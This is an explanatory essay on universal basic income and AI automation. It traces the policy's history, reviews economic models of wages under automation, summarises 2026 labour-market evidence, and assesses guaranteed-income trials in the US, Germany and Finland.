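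Conservatives disliked the plan's cost and the prospect of more than doubling the number of families on assistance. Friedman and other early supporters on the right stopped supporting it because it would have abolished only one welfare programme. On the left, the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented recipients, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned against the bill. The committee voted it down in November 1970 with votes from both sides. Guerra-Pujol believes the full Senate would have passed it.

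Nixon tried again in 1971 with a guarantee of $2,400 for a family of four, and this time Mills championed the plan, as Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill* reported. The House passed it, but the Finance Committee again rejected it. By then, in Michelmore's account, Nixon had decided that voters disliked a larger welfare state even when they would benefit from it. In 1972 he won re-election, carrying 49 states against George McGovern, who had suggested paying every American $1,000 a year.

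The return of high employment explains why Theobald's argument faded, but not why Nixon's plan failed, since the committee voted it down even as unemployment climbed to about 6 percent during 1970. Congress did adopt parts of the idea, creating a national minimum income for people who were elderly, blind or disabled in 1972 and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, in 1975. Moffitt regards the credit as a kind of NIT on a vast scale, but people with no earnings get nothing from it. Federal experiments with a full NIT, which had begun in 1968, continued after political interest had faded.

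### The European revival

Worries about automation in the United States peaked in 1927, 1964 and 1982, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). U.S. unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982. In Western Europe, unemployment stayed near that level for much of the decade, and the case for separating income from jobs gained new supporters there.

André Gorz, an Austrian-born French philosopher, argued in *Paths to Paradise* (1983) that microelectronics would keep reducing the amount of labour an economy needed. He expected that if governments left this to the market, a shrinking group would hold secure full-time jobs and everyone else would get odd jobs or nothing. He proposed sharing the work by requiring each person to do about 20,000 hours over a lifetime, equal to ten years of full-time work. People could spread out the hours as they liked, and in return they would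 receive a full income all their lives.

Gorz at first opposed paying the income without requiring work, because he feared society would use it to pension off the people it had excluded. He changed his mind in *Reclaiming Work*, which appeared in French in 1997. By then he thought jobs had become too irregular, and too dependent on knowledge acquired outside working hours, for anyone to measure a person's contribution in hours. He also thought making voluntary work compulsory would spoil the activities the requirement was meant to encourage.

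The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs came to support an unconditional payment while looking for a response to mass unemployment that did not rely on ever faster growth. He later defended the payment on grounds of fairness. In 1984 he and others at Louvain, writing as the Collectif Charles Fourier, won a prize for an essay on the idea. They used the money for a conference in September 1986, where participants founded the Basic Income European Network (BIEN). The network changed "European" to "Earth" in 2004.

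Governments showed little interest. A Dutch government advisory council recommended a partial basic income in 1985, but the cabinet rejected it. During the 1990s most European governments instead tied benefits more closely to looking for work. Unemployment fell late in the decade, and basic income remained mainly a subject for academics and small campaigns.

### From 47 percent to the Freedom Dividend

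In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability above 70 percent. They and a group of experts judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do the work of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to relate these judgements to nine measures of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill a job requires, and to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations.

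The 47 percent is an estimate of the share of jobs that might become technically possible to automate, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, the price of machines and the law. They also did not count new jobs. Many news reports presented the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of computerisation, but only about a quarter of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks, Arntz and her colleagues lowered the American figure to 9 percent. Looking at tasks is the better method, but their estimate still relied on Frey and Osborne's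 expert judgements from around 2013, so it is not a safe guide to what later AI can do.

Basic income soon reappeared in the newspapers. In 2015 Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, proposed in Project Syndicate an unconditional tax credit that the government could raise gradually as the rewards from work fell. With a gradual increase, a country could start before knowing which forecast was right.

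On 5 June 2016, Swiss voters decided on a much larger step, a constitutional right to an income sufficient for a dignified life, after campaigners collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The text left the amount to parliament, though the campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. Some of them marched through Zurich dressed as robots. In Geneva they laid out a gigantic poster that read "What would you do if your income were taken care of?", as Nicholson recalls in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. The government and parliament recommended voting no, and 77 percent of voters did. Registered unemployment was little more than 3 percent at the time, so the vote is weak evidence of what people would choose if jobs were scarce.

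In the United States, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang made automation the centre of his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) summarises his case. Yang claimed that AI and other technologies would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, paid for by a value-added tax, a tax on the value each firm adds to a product. The dividend would have been slightly below the official poverty line for a single person. Yang also expected it to create millions of jobs by raising spending, which assumes that firms would still need people to meet the extra demand.

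Yang dropped out in February 2020, when unemployment was 3.5 percent. His forecast covered about another decade, but there was no sign of it yet in the labour market. Two months later the pandemic had pushed unemployment above 14 percent, and Congress was sending most adults $1,200. Stanford HAI counts these payments as a type of UBI, but they were lump sums with an income limit, and Congress meant them to replace income lost in the pandemic.

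## Will machines leave most people without paid work?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The clearest warning in the data is that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well. But AI is improving fast, and the reasons earlier machines left plenty of work for people may not apply to a machine that can learn almost any job.

### Why earlier machines did not end employment

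In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a collection of tasks. Automation takes some tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more of them or have money left for other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). In their model, this effect always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

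Suppose a factory sells 1,000 shirts a week for 20 each, and each shirt takes 16 of labour and 4 of cloth. A machine that costs 2 per shirt halves the labour, so the price falls to 14. If sales doubled, the factory would need as many workers as before. If sales did not rise, as with Russell's pins, the workers would lose 8,000 a week in wages, but shoppers would save 6,000 and the machine's supplier would receive 2,000. Shoppers and the supplier can spend that 8,000, and whether their spending creates jobs depends on how much human labour goes into the things they buy.

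The benefit to shoppers can also be small. A machine that cost 7 per shirt would displace just as much labour but lower the price only to 19. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, because they replace workers without making society much richer.

The balance between these effects had become less favourable to workers before generative AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred displacement and reinstatement from industry data rather than counting tasks directly, so the split between the two is less certain than the slowdown itself.

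Wages can also fall when employment does not. The early nineteenth-century British economist David Ricardo at first thought machinery would benefit workers, but later decided it could hurt them. As the economist Paul Krugman explains, a technology that shifts demand strongly from labour to capital can push wages down while GDP rises. Economists still disagree about whether this happened in Ricardo's Britain, partly because the data are poor.

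### The lump of labour dispute

Economists often accuse people who predict mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so no new job replaces one taken by a machine. This is a mistake because when a shirt factory automates its sewing, the money saved is spent on something else, which supports other jobs.

A pessimist can accept that the amount of work is not fixed. In Leontief's example, horses lost their jobs while demand for transport was growing. Optimists must therefore also assume that people will keep an advantage at some of the new work.

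The usual defence of that assumption is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types twice as fast as any secretary still hires one, because every hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. By the same reasoning, people would still have work to do even if machines were better at everything, as long as the machines had more valuable things to do.

This works because surgeons are scarce. Training another one takes more than a decade, but a company can run another copy of an AI system on any suitable computer. If a copy costs 2 an hour to run and does a secretary's work twice as fast, an employer who cares only about cost will pay a human secretary at most 1 an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that people can find some gainful trade, but not that they can live on what it pays. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people who make economic arguments in these debates keep assuming their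 critics misunderstand basic principles, while key assumptions go unstated. The assumption that machines are scarce is a good example.

Every past forecast of permanent mass unemployment has failed, which is real evidence that people will keep finding paid work. But past machines did particular tasks well, and people could move to new ones. The record is much weaker evidence about machines that could learn those new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people.

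### Low wages, no jobs, or good jobs in a few tasks

People might still have jobs, but at wages too low to live on. Machine-made goods would become cheaper, so a low wage might buy a great deal of entertainment and software. But it might buy very little housing, because land would still be scarce and machine owners would also want it.

Jobs could disappear altogether if employing a person cost more than the work was worth. Employers have to train, supervise and insure people and correct their mistakes, and a minimum wage limits how far they can cut pay to offset those costs. The same technology would therefore cause mass unemployment in a country with a high minimum wage and mass low pay in a country without one.

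Wages could instead stay high if there were still necessary tasks that only people could do. Everyone might share in this work, or it might go to a minority with rare skills.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Which of these happens depends on how fast machines take over tasks compared with how fast the economy builds machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines being able to do every task. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a limit, which rises steadily with computing power and AI capabilities. Tasks in the model are complements, so doing more of one does not easily make up for doing less of another.

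A simplified version of the model has 100 workers and *M* machines. Each machine can do one worker's share of any automated task, and only people can do a proportion *h* of the tasks. Workers are scarce, and earn more than machines, only if *h* is greater than 100/(100 + *M*), the workers' share of the combined workforce. If workers are scarce and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is 1 ÷ ((1 − *h*)²/*M* + *h*²/100) and the wage is (*h* × output/100)². If workers are not scarce, output is 100 + *M* and the wage is 1.

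| Machines | Tasks only people can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 357 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 300 | 10% | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1,980 | 3.92 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2,100 | 1.00 | 5% |

From the first row to the second, machines become able to do more tasks, but their number stays the same. The human tasks need only 40 workers. The other 60 compete with machines, and because all workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Output rises by 12 percent while the wage halves. Once the economy has built more machines, people become scarce again in the human tasks, and the wage rises to nearly twice its original level. If the last human tasks then disappear, the wage returns to 1 however many machines there are.

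That wage of 1 is what a worker could produce without machines. It is a floor only because this version contains no land, energy or other fixed resource. If it did, and demand for them from machine use raised their price, people could end up worse off than if they had worked without machines.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. Wages can fall if automation moves too quickly, even if some tasks are never automated.

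Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Under business as usual, output grows by about 2 percent a year and total wages grow almost as fast. In their baseline AGI scenario, machines take over all tasks within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse some time before automation is complete. An aggressive version takes five years, in line with a short timeline suggested by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the remaining scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but people keep a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse and later recover, much as in the top three rows of the table.

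People living through a collapse might not know early on whether it was temporary, since wages would be falling in either case. The assumption that workers are interchangeable makes the recovery look easier than it would be. If the remaining tasks required years of training or an unusual talent, some people would earn the high wage in the third row while others stayed on the low one in the second. The simulations take the speed of automation as given, so they do not show which scenario is likely.

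### Trammell and Patel on capital without labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) discuss the case in the last row of the table. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour complemented each other. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, extra hammers lose value and workers become more valuable.

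Full automation would remove that limit, because owners could build robots to hold the hammers and keep accumulating capital without running short of workers. In the example, total wages would stay at 100 while machines produced the rest of a growing output, so the labour share would fall towards zero. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up controlling all the galaxies.

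Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that the labour share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. The essay argues that if machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, so even a share near zero could coexist with high wages if output were large enough. But the people who owned capital would have most of the wealth and power.

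Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the argument is hard to follow because it mixes several separate matters, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. If a data centre's chips lasted five years, its owners would get richer more slowly than its gross income suggests, because they would have to spend part of that income on replacing the chips. Depreciation makes capital accumulate more slowly, but it does not by itself give workers an advantage over machines.

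### The work that people might keep

The economic case for lasting human employment rests partly on bottlenecks. If machines do nine of the ten tasks in a job, the worker can spend all day on the tenth, and its value rises because the other nine have become cheap. A doctor whose software reads scans and writes up notes could examine many more patients. This mechanism raises wages in the third row of the table.

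High pay for a bottleneck task also gives developers a strong incentive to automate it. The argument holds only if some tasks stay difficult for machines even when developers could make a fortune by automating them. Some physical work may stay difficult for a long time, but nobody has identified a task that machines could never learn.

Some paid work could survive because people want a human to do it. They may prefer a human teacher, priest or musician even if a machine gives the same lesson, sermon or concert, and voters may insist on human judges. Economists would call this labour a luxury if people spent a growing share of their income on it as they got richer.

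Even a modest preference for services performed by people could support high wages. Suppose output per person is 100, of which 60 goes to labour. Machines then raise output to 1,000, and people spend a tenth of it on these services. Labour income rises to 100, two-thirds more than before, although labour's share of output falls from 60 to 10 percent. If people spend only 2 percent on these services, labour income falls to 20, a third of its old level.

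Present habits are a poor guide to that percentage. Customers who pay twice as much for a human waiter might not pay a hundred times as much, and people who grow up with machines may care less about being served by a human. Much of the money could also go to a few stars. People still watch human chess champions decades after programs surpassed them, but few players make a living from tournaments. If a few people owned most of the capital, other people's jobs would depend on what those owners wanted from them.

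### The labour market in 2026

The best American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, while employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 4 percent.

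Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be had it kept pace with the rest. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mainly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people, and base pay has barely changed. The declines are mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

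The 19 percent gap is not the share of young people who lost work, because it also widens when a school leaver becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, which lowers employment in one occupation and raises it in the other. Employment of the whole age group in the sample was only about 2 percent below its 2022 level.

Critics of the study's first version offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap remains after they allow for each occupation's exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious problem for them, because the gap shrinks when they control for the schooling an occupation requires. A general slump in graduate hiring could therefore explain part of the gap, though AI could also have caused such a slump. The gap is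 also smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The central bank estimates that there were 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

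Canadian evidence points more towards a general slowdown. A Statistics Canada study of November 2026, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally risen up to December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but it traces this increased difficulty to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Workers left or lost jobs in those occupations at about the same rate as others.

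The studies make it plausible that AI has affected entry-level hiring in some countries, but they rule out a large loss of jobs so far. They can't yet settle AI's total effect because little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest, as DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out. A hiring slowdown also hurts people who have never had a job, and they usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

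### Capabilities and forecasts

AI is improving much faster than employment statistics are changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure AI's progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

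These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. Models did worse when METR tested their judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Many jobs include such work, which helps explain why a model can write excellent code without replacing a whole team.

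Forecasts of full automation differ by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

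The survey also predates most of the progress that METR measured. In *Updates from METR report*, a response to an earlier METR study that month, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. Automating AI research would still leave nursing, building and most other work to people at first, though machines that do those jobs could then arrive sooner. The researchers in Grace's survey were asked what machines could do, so even their dates don't account for the years employers would need to adopt the machines, or for jobs that survive because customers want a person.

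## Do people work less when they receive a guaranteed income?

On average, people work slightly less when they receive an unconditional income. In the most careful recent trial, low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month worked one to two fewer hours a week than similar people who received $50 a month, and their employment rate was about 4 percentage points lower.

The size of the drop in working hours matters because forecasts of full automation differ by decades, so a government might start paying a guaranteed income while the economy still needs most people to work. The lost hours would then reduce output and the tax revenue that funds the payments. Losing those hours would matter much less once machines could do the same work.

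The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which decide by chance who gets the money. The people who don't receive it form a control group, and their later work indicates how much recipients would have worked without the payment. "Working less" here means working less than the control group, so recipients who work less in this sense may still work more than they did before the trial.

### The negative income tax experiments

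The US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax (NIT) between 1968 and the early 1980s. They took place in cities in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. About 8,700 people took part. Researchers assigned low-income families either to a control group or to one of several plans, which differed in the size of the payment and how fast it shrank as a family earned more.

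A negative income tax has both an income effect and a substitution effect on the families it pays. Economists could try to separate the two by comparing plans, but the average result combines them.

Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, reported that husbands, wives and single mothers all worked fewer hours in every test area. Gary Burtless of the Brookings Institution later averaged the results and calculated that husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year than the control group and wives 93 fewer, as quoted in *a universal basic income and work* (2014). That is about three weeks of full-time work for husbands and a little over two for wives. Wives still cut their hours by a larger share, because they worked less to begin with. Philip Robins, who compared the same four experiments in 1985, estimated the reduction at about two weeks for husbands and three for wives and single mothers.

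Supporters of the negative income tax (NIT) had argued that it would encourage work, and Moffitt thought these results cast doubt on that. But the argument was mainly about people on existing welfare programmes, who could lose almost a dollar in benefits for each dollar they earned. The experiments mostly enrolled families who already had jobs, and an NIT reduced how much money those families gained from an extra hour of work.

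The experiments also had serious flaws. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in the random assignment, families who declined to take part or dropped out, and misreported income. Misreporting was a particular danger because a family could raise its payment by hiding earnings. With a 50 percent withdrawal rate, a family received another $500 for each $1,000 it failed to report, while a control family gained nothing by hiding the same amount. Researchers who relied on the families' own reports would have mistaken some unreported work for a reduction in work.

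Dropouts could have the same effect. A family that earned too much to receive a payment had little reason to keep answering surveys. If such families left, the remaining recipients would seem to work less than the whole group did. But control families had even less reason to stay, and their departures could bias the comparison in either direction.

In 1986 economists reanalyzed the experiments' data for a conference. The conference overview, *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, reports that most results were similar to those already published, but that the reanalysis gave no reliable support to an earlier finding that the payments broke up many marriages.

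Supporters and opponents of a guaranteed income have both quoted these results ever since. In *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* (1993), Hum and Simpson reviewed the four experiments and a fifth in Canada and concluded that researchers had found few adverse effects. Someone worried about cost could reply that a loss of two or three weeks' work adds up when millions of people receive the payment.

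### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The OpenResearch study isolates the income effect because its payments did not depend on earnings. OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, worked with two charities that enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in 19 counties in and around Dallas and Chicago. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the larger payment equalled about 40 percent of that. It counted as a gift, so recipients paid no tax on it.

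This design avoided the worst problems of the NIT experiments. Nobody could get a larger payment by hiding earnings, and the $50 gave the control group a reason to stay in touch. After two and a half years, 96 percent of participants still answered the main survey. For most participants, Vivalt and colleagues also obtained the earnings and employment records that employers must send to state unemployment insurance agencies.

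Vivalt and colleagues estimate in the January 2026 revision of their paper that the payment reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points, from 63 percent in the control group. Their September 2025 revision put the loss at 3.9 points. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30 hours. Their income apart from the payment was about $1,800 a year, or roughly 5 percent, lower.

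OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a gap of about 2 points for the same trial, with 72 percent of recipients and 74 percent of the control group having jobs by the end. The 4.1-point estimate combines surveys, which alone show a loss of 2.3 points, with employers' records, which alone show a loss of 6.6. Employers' records miss most self-employment and gig work, so they would exaggerate the loss if recipients had moved into such work, but the surveys show no sign of that. The combined figure is the better estimate because it uses employers' records where the researchers had them and surveys for everyone else.

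Recipients' partners also cut their hours, by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar the programme paid, recipients earned about 16 cents less and the whole household about 28 cents less. The household figure is rougher, because participants gave their household's income as a single number and the researchers adjusted it downwards.

Most of the lost hours came from people who had no job. Recipients who cut back had mostly left their main job rather than a second one. One reason may be that low-paid workers often cannot choose their hours. When the study began, 44 percent of participants with jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours. The gap in employment grew during the trial, then seemed to narrow towards the end, when recipients were looking harder for work.

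#### What they did with the time

Participants regularly filled in a 24-hour diary on a phone app. The diaries show that recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less, close to the survey figure. The largest share of the extra time went to leisure, and some went to travel other than commuting. The researchers can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. A follow-up study, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), found limited changes in how household members divided work.

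Recipients were more likely than the control group to be looking for work, but they sent fewer applications, and their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, security and treatment by managers, and found no overall improvement, although supporters of a guaranteed income often hope that people will use it to hold out for a better job. The results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

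Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but the study found no clear increase in the number who did, and no significant increase in education. Before the results came out, the researchers asked other economists to predict them. Those from the National Bureau of Economic Research predicted the fall in work fairly well but were too optimistic about wages and education.

Some recipients' working lives changed much more than the average. OpenResearch describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son, and Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week and took a break in which he mostly played video games. Lisa used the money to accept a lower-paid job in a new field and was later promoted twice.

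OpenResearch found that recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job than people of the same age in the control group, but it found no significant effect on those over 30. Single parents also reduced their work more than other recipients. These differences between groups are only suggestive, because they are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

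Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the lost work reduced tax revenue by about 4 cents for each dollar paid, because people on low incomes pay little tax. They also point out that recipients chose to give up some earnings for free time, so recipients must have valued the time more than the money.

### The German trial

A German trial that began in June 2021 tested a similar payment. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen used donations to pay 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, and 1,580 others formed the control group. All participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and none was unemployed at the start. The payment raised recipients' household income by 46 to 110 percent.

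*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records to measure employment, rather than participants' own accounts. Employment was the same among people who received the basic income and people who did not. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3 percent of them switched to part-time work, although a change that small could be due to chance. About 3 percent more of them enrolled in training or education. The money did not help people change jobs, although the researchers had expected it to.

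The German trial was too small to contradict the American result. It can rule out only changes in employment of more than about 5 points in either direction, and the American estimate of 4.1 points falls within that range. The estimated fall in hours is the same in both trials. If the effects on employment do differ, the participants' circumstances could explain why, since the Germans had no partner at home to share the costs if they stopped earning, and only 58 percent of the Americans had a job when they enrolled.

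Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the shorter hours cost the German government about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment. That is nearly twice the American share, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true cost could be zero.

### Finland's test of incentives

In an experiment in 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government chose 2,000 people at random from those receiving the minimum unemployment benefit and replaced the benefit with a tax-free basic income of €560 a month. This was about what they already received after tax, so it made them no richer while they were out of work. But they could keep the whole €560 if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one.

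The trial was therefore mainly a test of the substitution effect. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2021) that a person in the control group who took a job paying €2,000 a month would have lost an average of 65.5 percent of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits. The basic income cut the loss to 42.5 percent. On these averages, the monthly gain from taking the job would have been €690 for a person in the control group and €1,150 for a person on the basic income.

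This large improvement in incentives made little difference to how much people worked. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be from 2.3 fewer days to 5.4 more, so a large increase is unlikely. The evidence is strong for this group because participation was compulsory and the researchers could follow everyone in official records.

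The response may have been weak partly because many recipients could not get the jobs that had become more rewarding. The gain from working was largest at wages of about €1,700 to €2,500 a month, but long-term unemployment was common among recipients, and a third had only a basic education.

In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But on 1 January 2018 the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, and this affected the two groups differently. The second-year figure therefore combines the effects of the basic income and the new rules, and Verho and colleagues do not try to separate them.

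Recipients kept using employment services at a high rate even though nobody required them to. However, people who joined training and similar programmes received extra money for doing so, which makes their continued use of the services weaker evidence against work requirements.

### A payment without a tax

| Trial | Effect it mainly tests | Employment | Time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax | Income and substitution | Not averaged here | Husbands 119 hours a year less, wives 93 less |
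| OpenResearch | Income | 4.1 points lower | 1.3 hours a week less |
| Germany | Income | No effect found, within about 5 points | 1.3 hours a week less |
| Finland, first year | Substitution | Not averaged here | 1.5 days a year more, possibly due to chance |

None of the three recent trials raised anyone's taxes. Charities paid for the basic income in Germany and distributed the payments in Texas and Illinois. Finland had hoped to include people with jobs, but the tax authority said it could not change their tax rates in time, so the government did not change the tax schedule.

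A national scheme funded by income tax would add a substitution effect that the OpenResearch and German trials left out, because the tax would reduce what people keep from each extra hour of work. For low-paid workers, this effect and the income effect of the payment both discourage work, so the trials probably understate how much these workers would cut back under a tax-funded UBI.

The Finnish trial has the same problem, because a tax high enough to fund €560 a month for every adult would have cancelled part of the improvement in work incentives. The negative income tax experiments are closer to a real scheme in this respect, because participating families faced a lower reward for extra work.

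### Why the headlines conflict

Many smaller American pilots have reported that a guaranteed income helps people find work. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens" employment. It cites a Seattle pilot in which the share of participants with jobs rose from 37 to 66 percent.

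In the OpenResearch study, employment rose from 58 to 72 percent among recipients and from 59 to 74 percent in the control group, as the whole economy recovered from the pandemic. The rise among recipients does not show that the money helped, because employment rose about as much among similar people who went without it.

The memo also claims that people who worked less had often given up a second or third job and spent the time with their families. Some certainly did, but in the OpenResearch trial, which had far better data than most, those who worked less mostly left their main jobs, and recipients on average spent no more time on childcare.

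Even randomised trials disagree. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 35 of them had both a randomised design and published results, and 30 of those reported the effect on employment. The estimates range from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. The four largest trials, which paid more than half of all the recipients, show an average fall of 3.2 points:

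| Trial | Recipients | Effect on employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (BIG:LEAP) | 3,202 | −4.0 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts (Chelsea Eats) | 1,067 | +0.2 |
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch) | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California (Compton Pledge) | 695 | −5.0 |
| Average of these four | | −3.2 |
| Average of all 30 trials | | +0.8 |

#### Small samples

Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer. Suppose a trial has 150 recipients and 150 controls, each with a one in two chance of having a job, and the payment does not change that chance. Luck alone will often make the groups' employment rates differ by several percentage points, and one time in 20 they will differ by more than about 11 points. Most of the small trials could not detect an effect as small as the one OpenResearch found.

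Averaging many small trials reduces this problem but does not remove it. The 30 estimates vary so much that their average is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the true effect could be a moderate fall in employment or a rise. The average also gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,202. Weighting each trial in Corinth and Mayhew's list by its number of recipients changes the average from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 0.4.

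#### People who stop answering

Most pilots relied on surveys, and many participants stopped answering them. An average of 37 percent dropped out in the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate this. Dropout can make a pilot appear to have an effect when it had none.

Suppose that 50 of 100 recipients and 50 of 100 controls have jobs, and that 40 people then leave each group. If 25 of the 40 recipients who leave are out of work, 35 of the remaining 60 have jobs, or 58 percent. If 20 of the 40 controls who leave are out of work, 30 of the remaining 60 have jobs, or 50 percent. The surveys would show that the payment raised employment by 8 points, although it had no effect. If recipients with jobs were more likely to leave, the surveys would wrongly show that the payment reduced employment.

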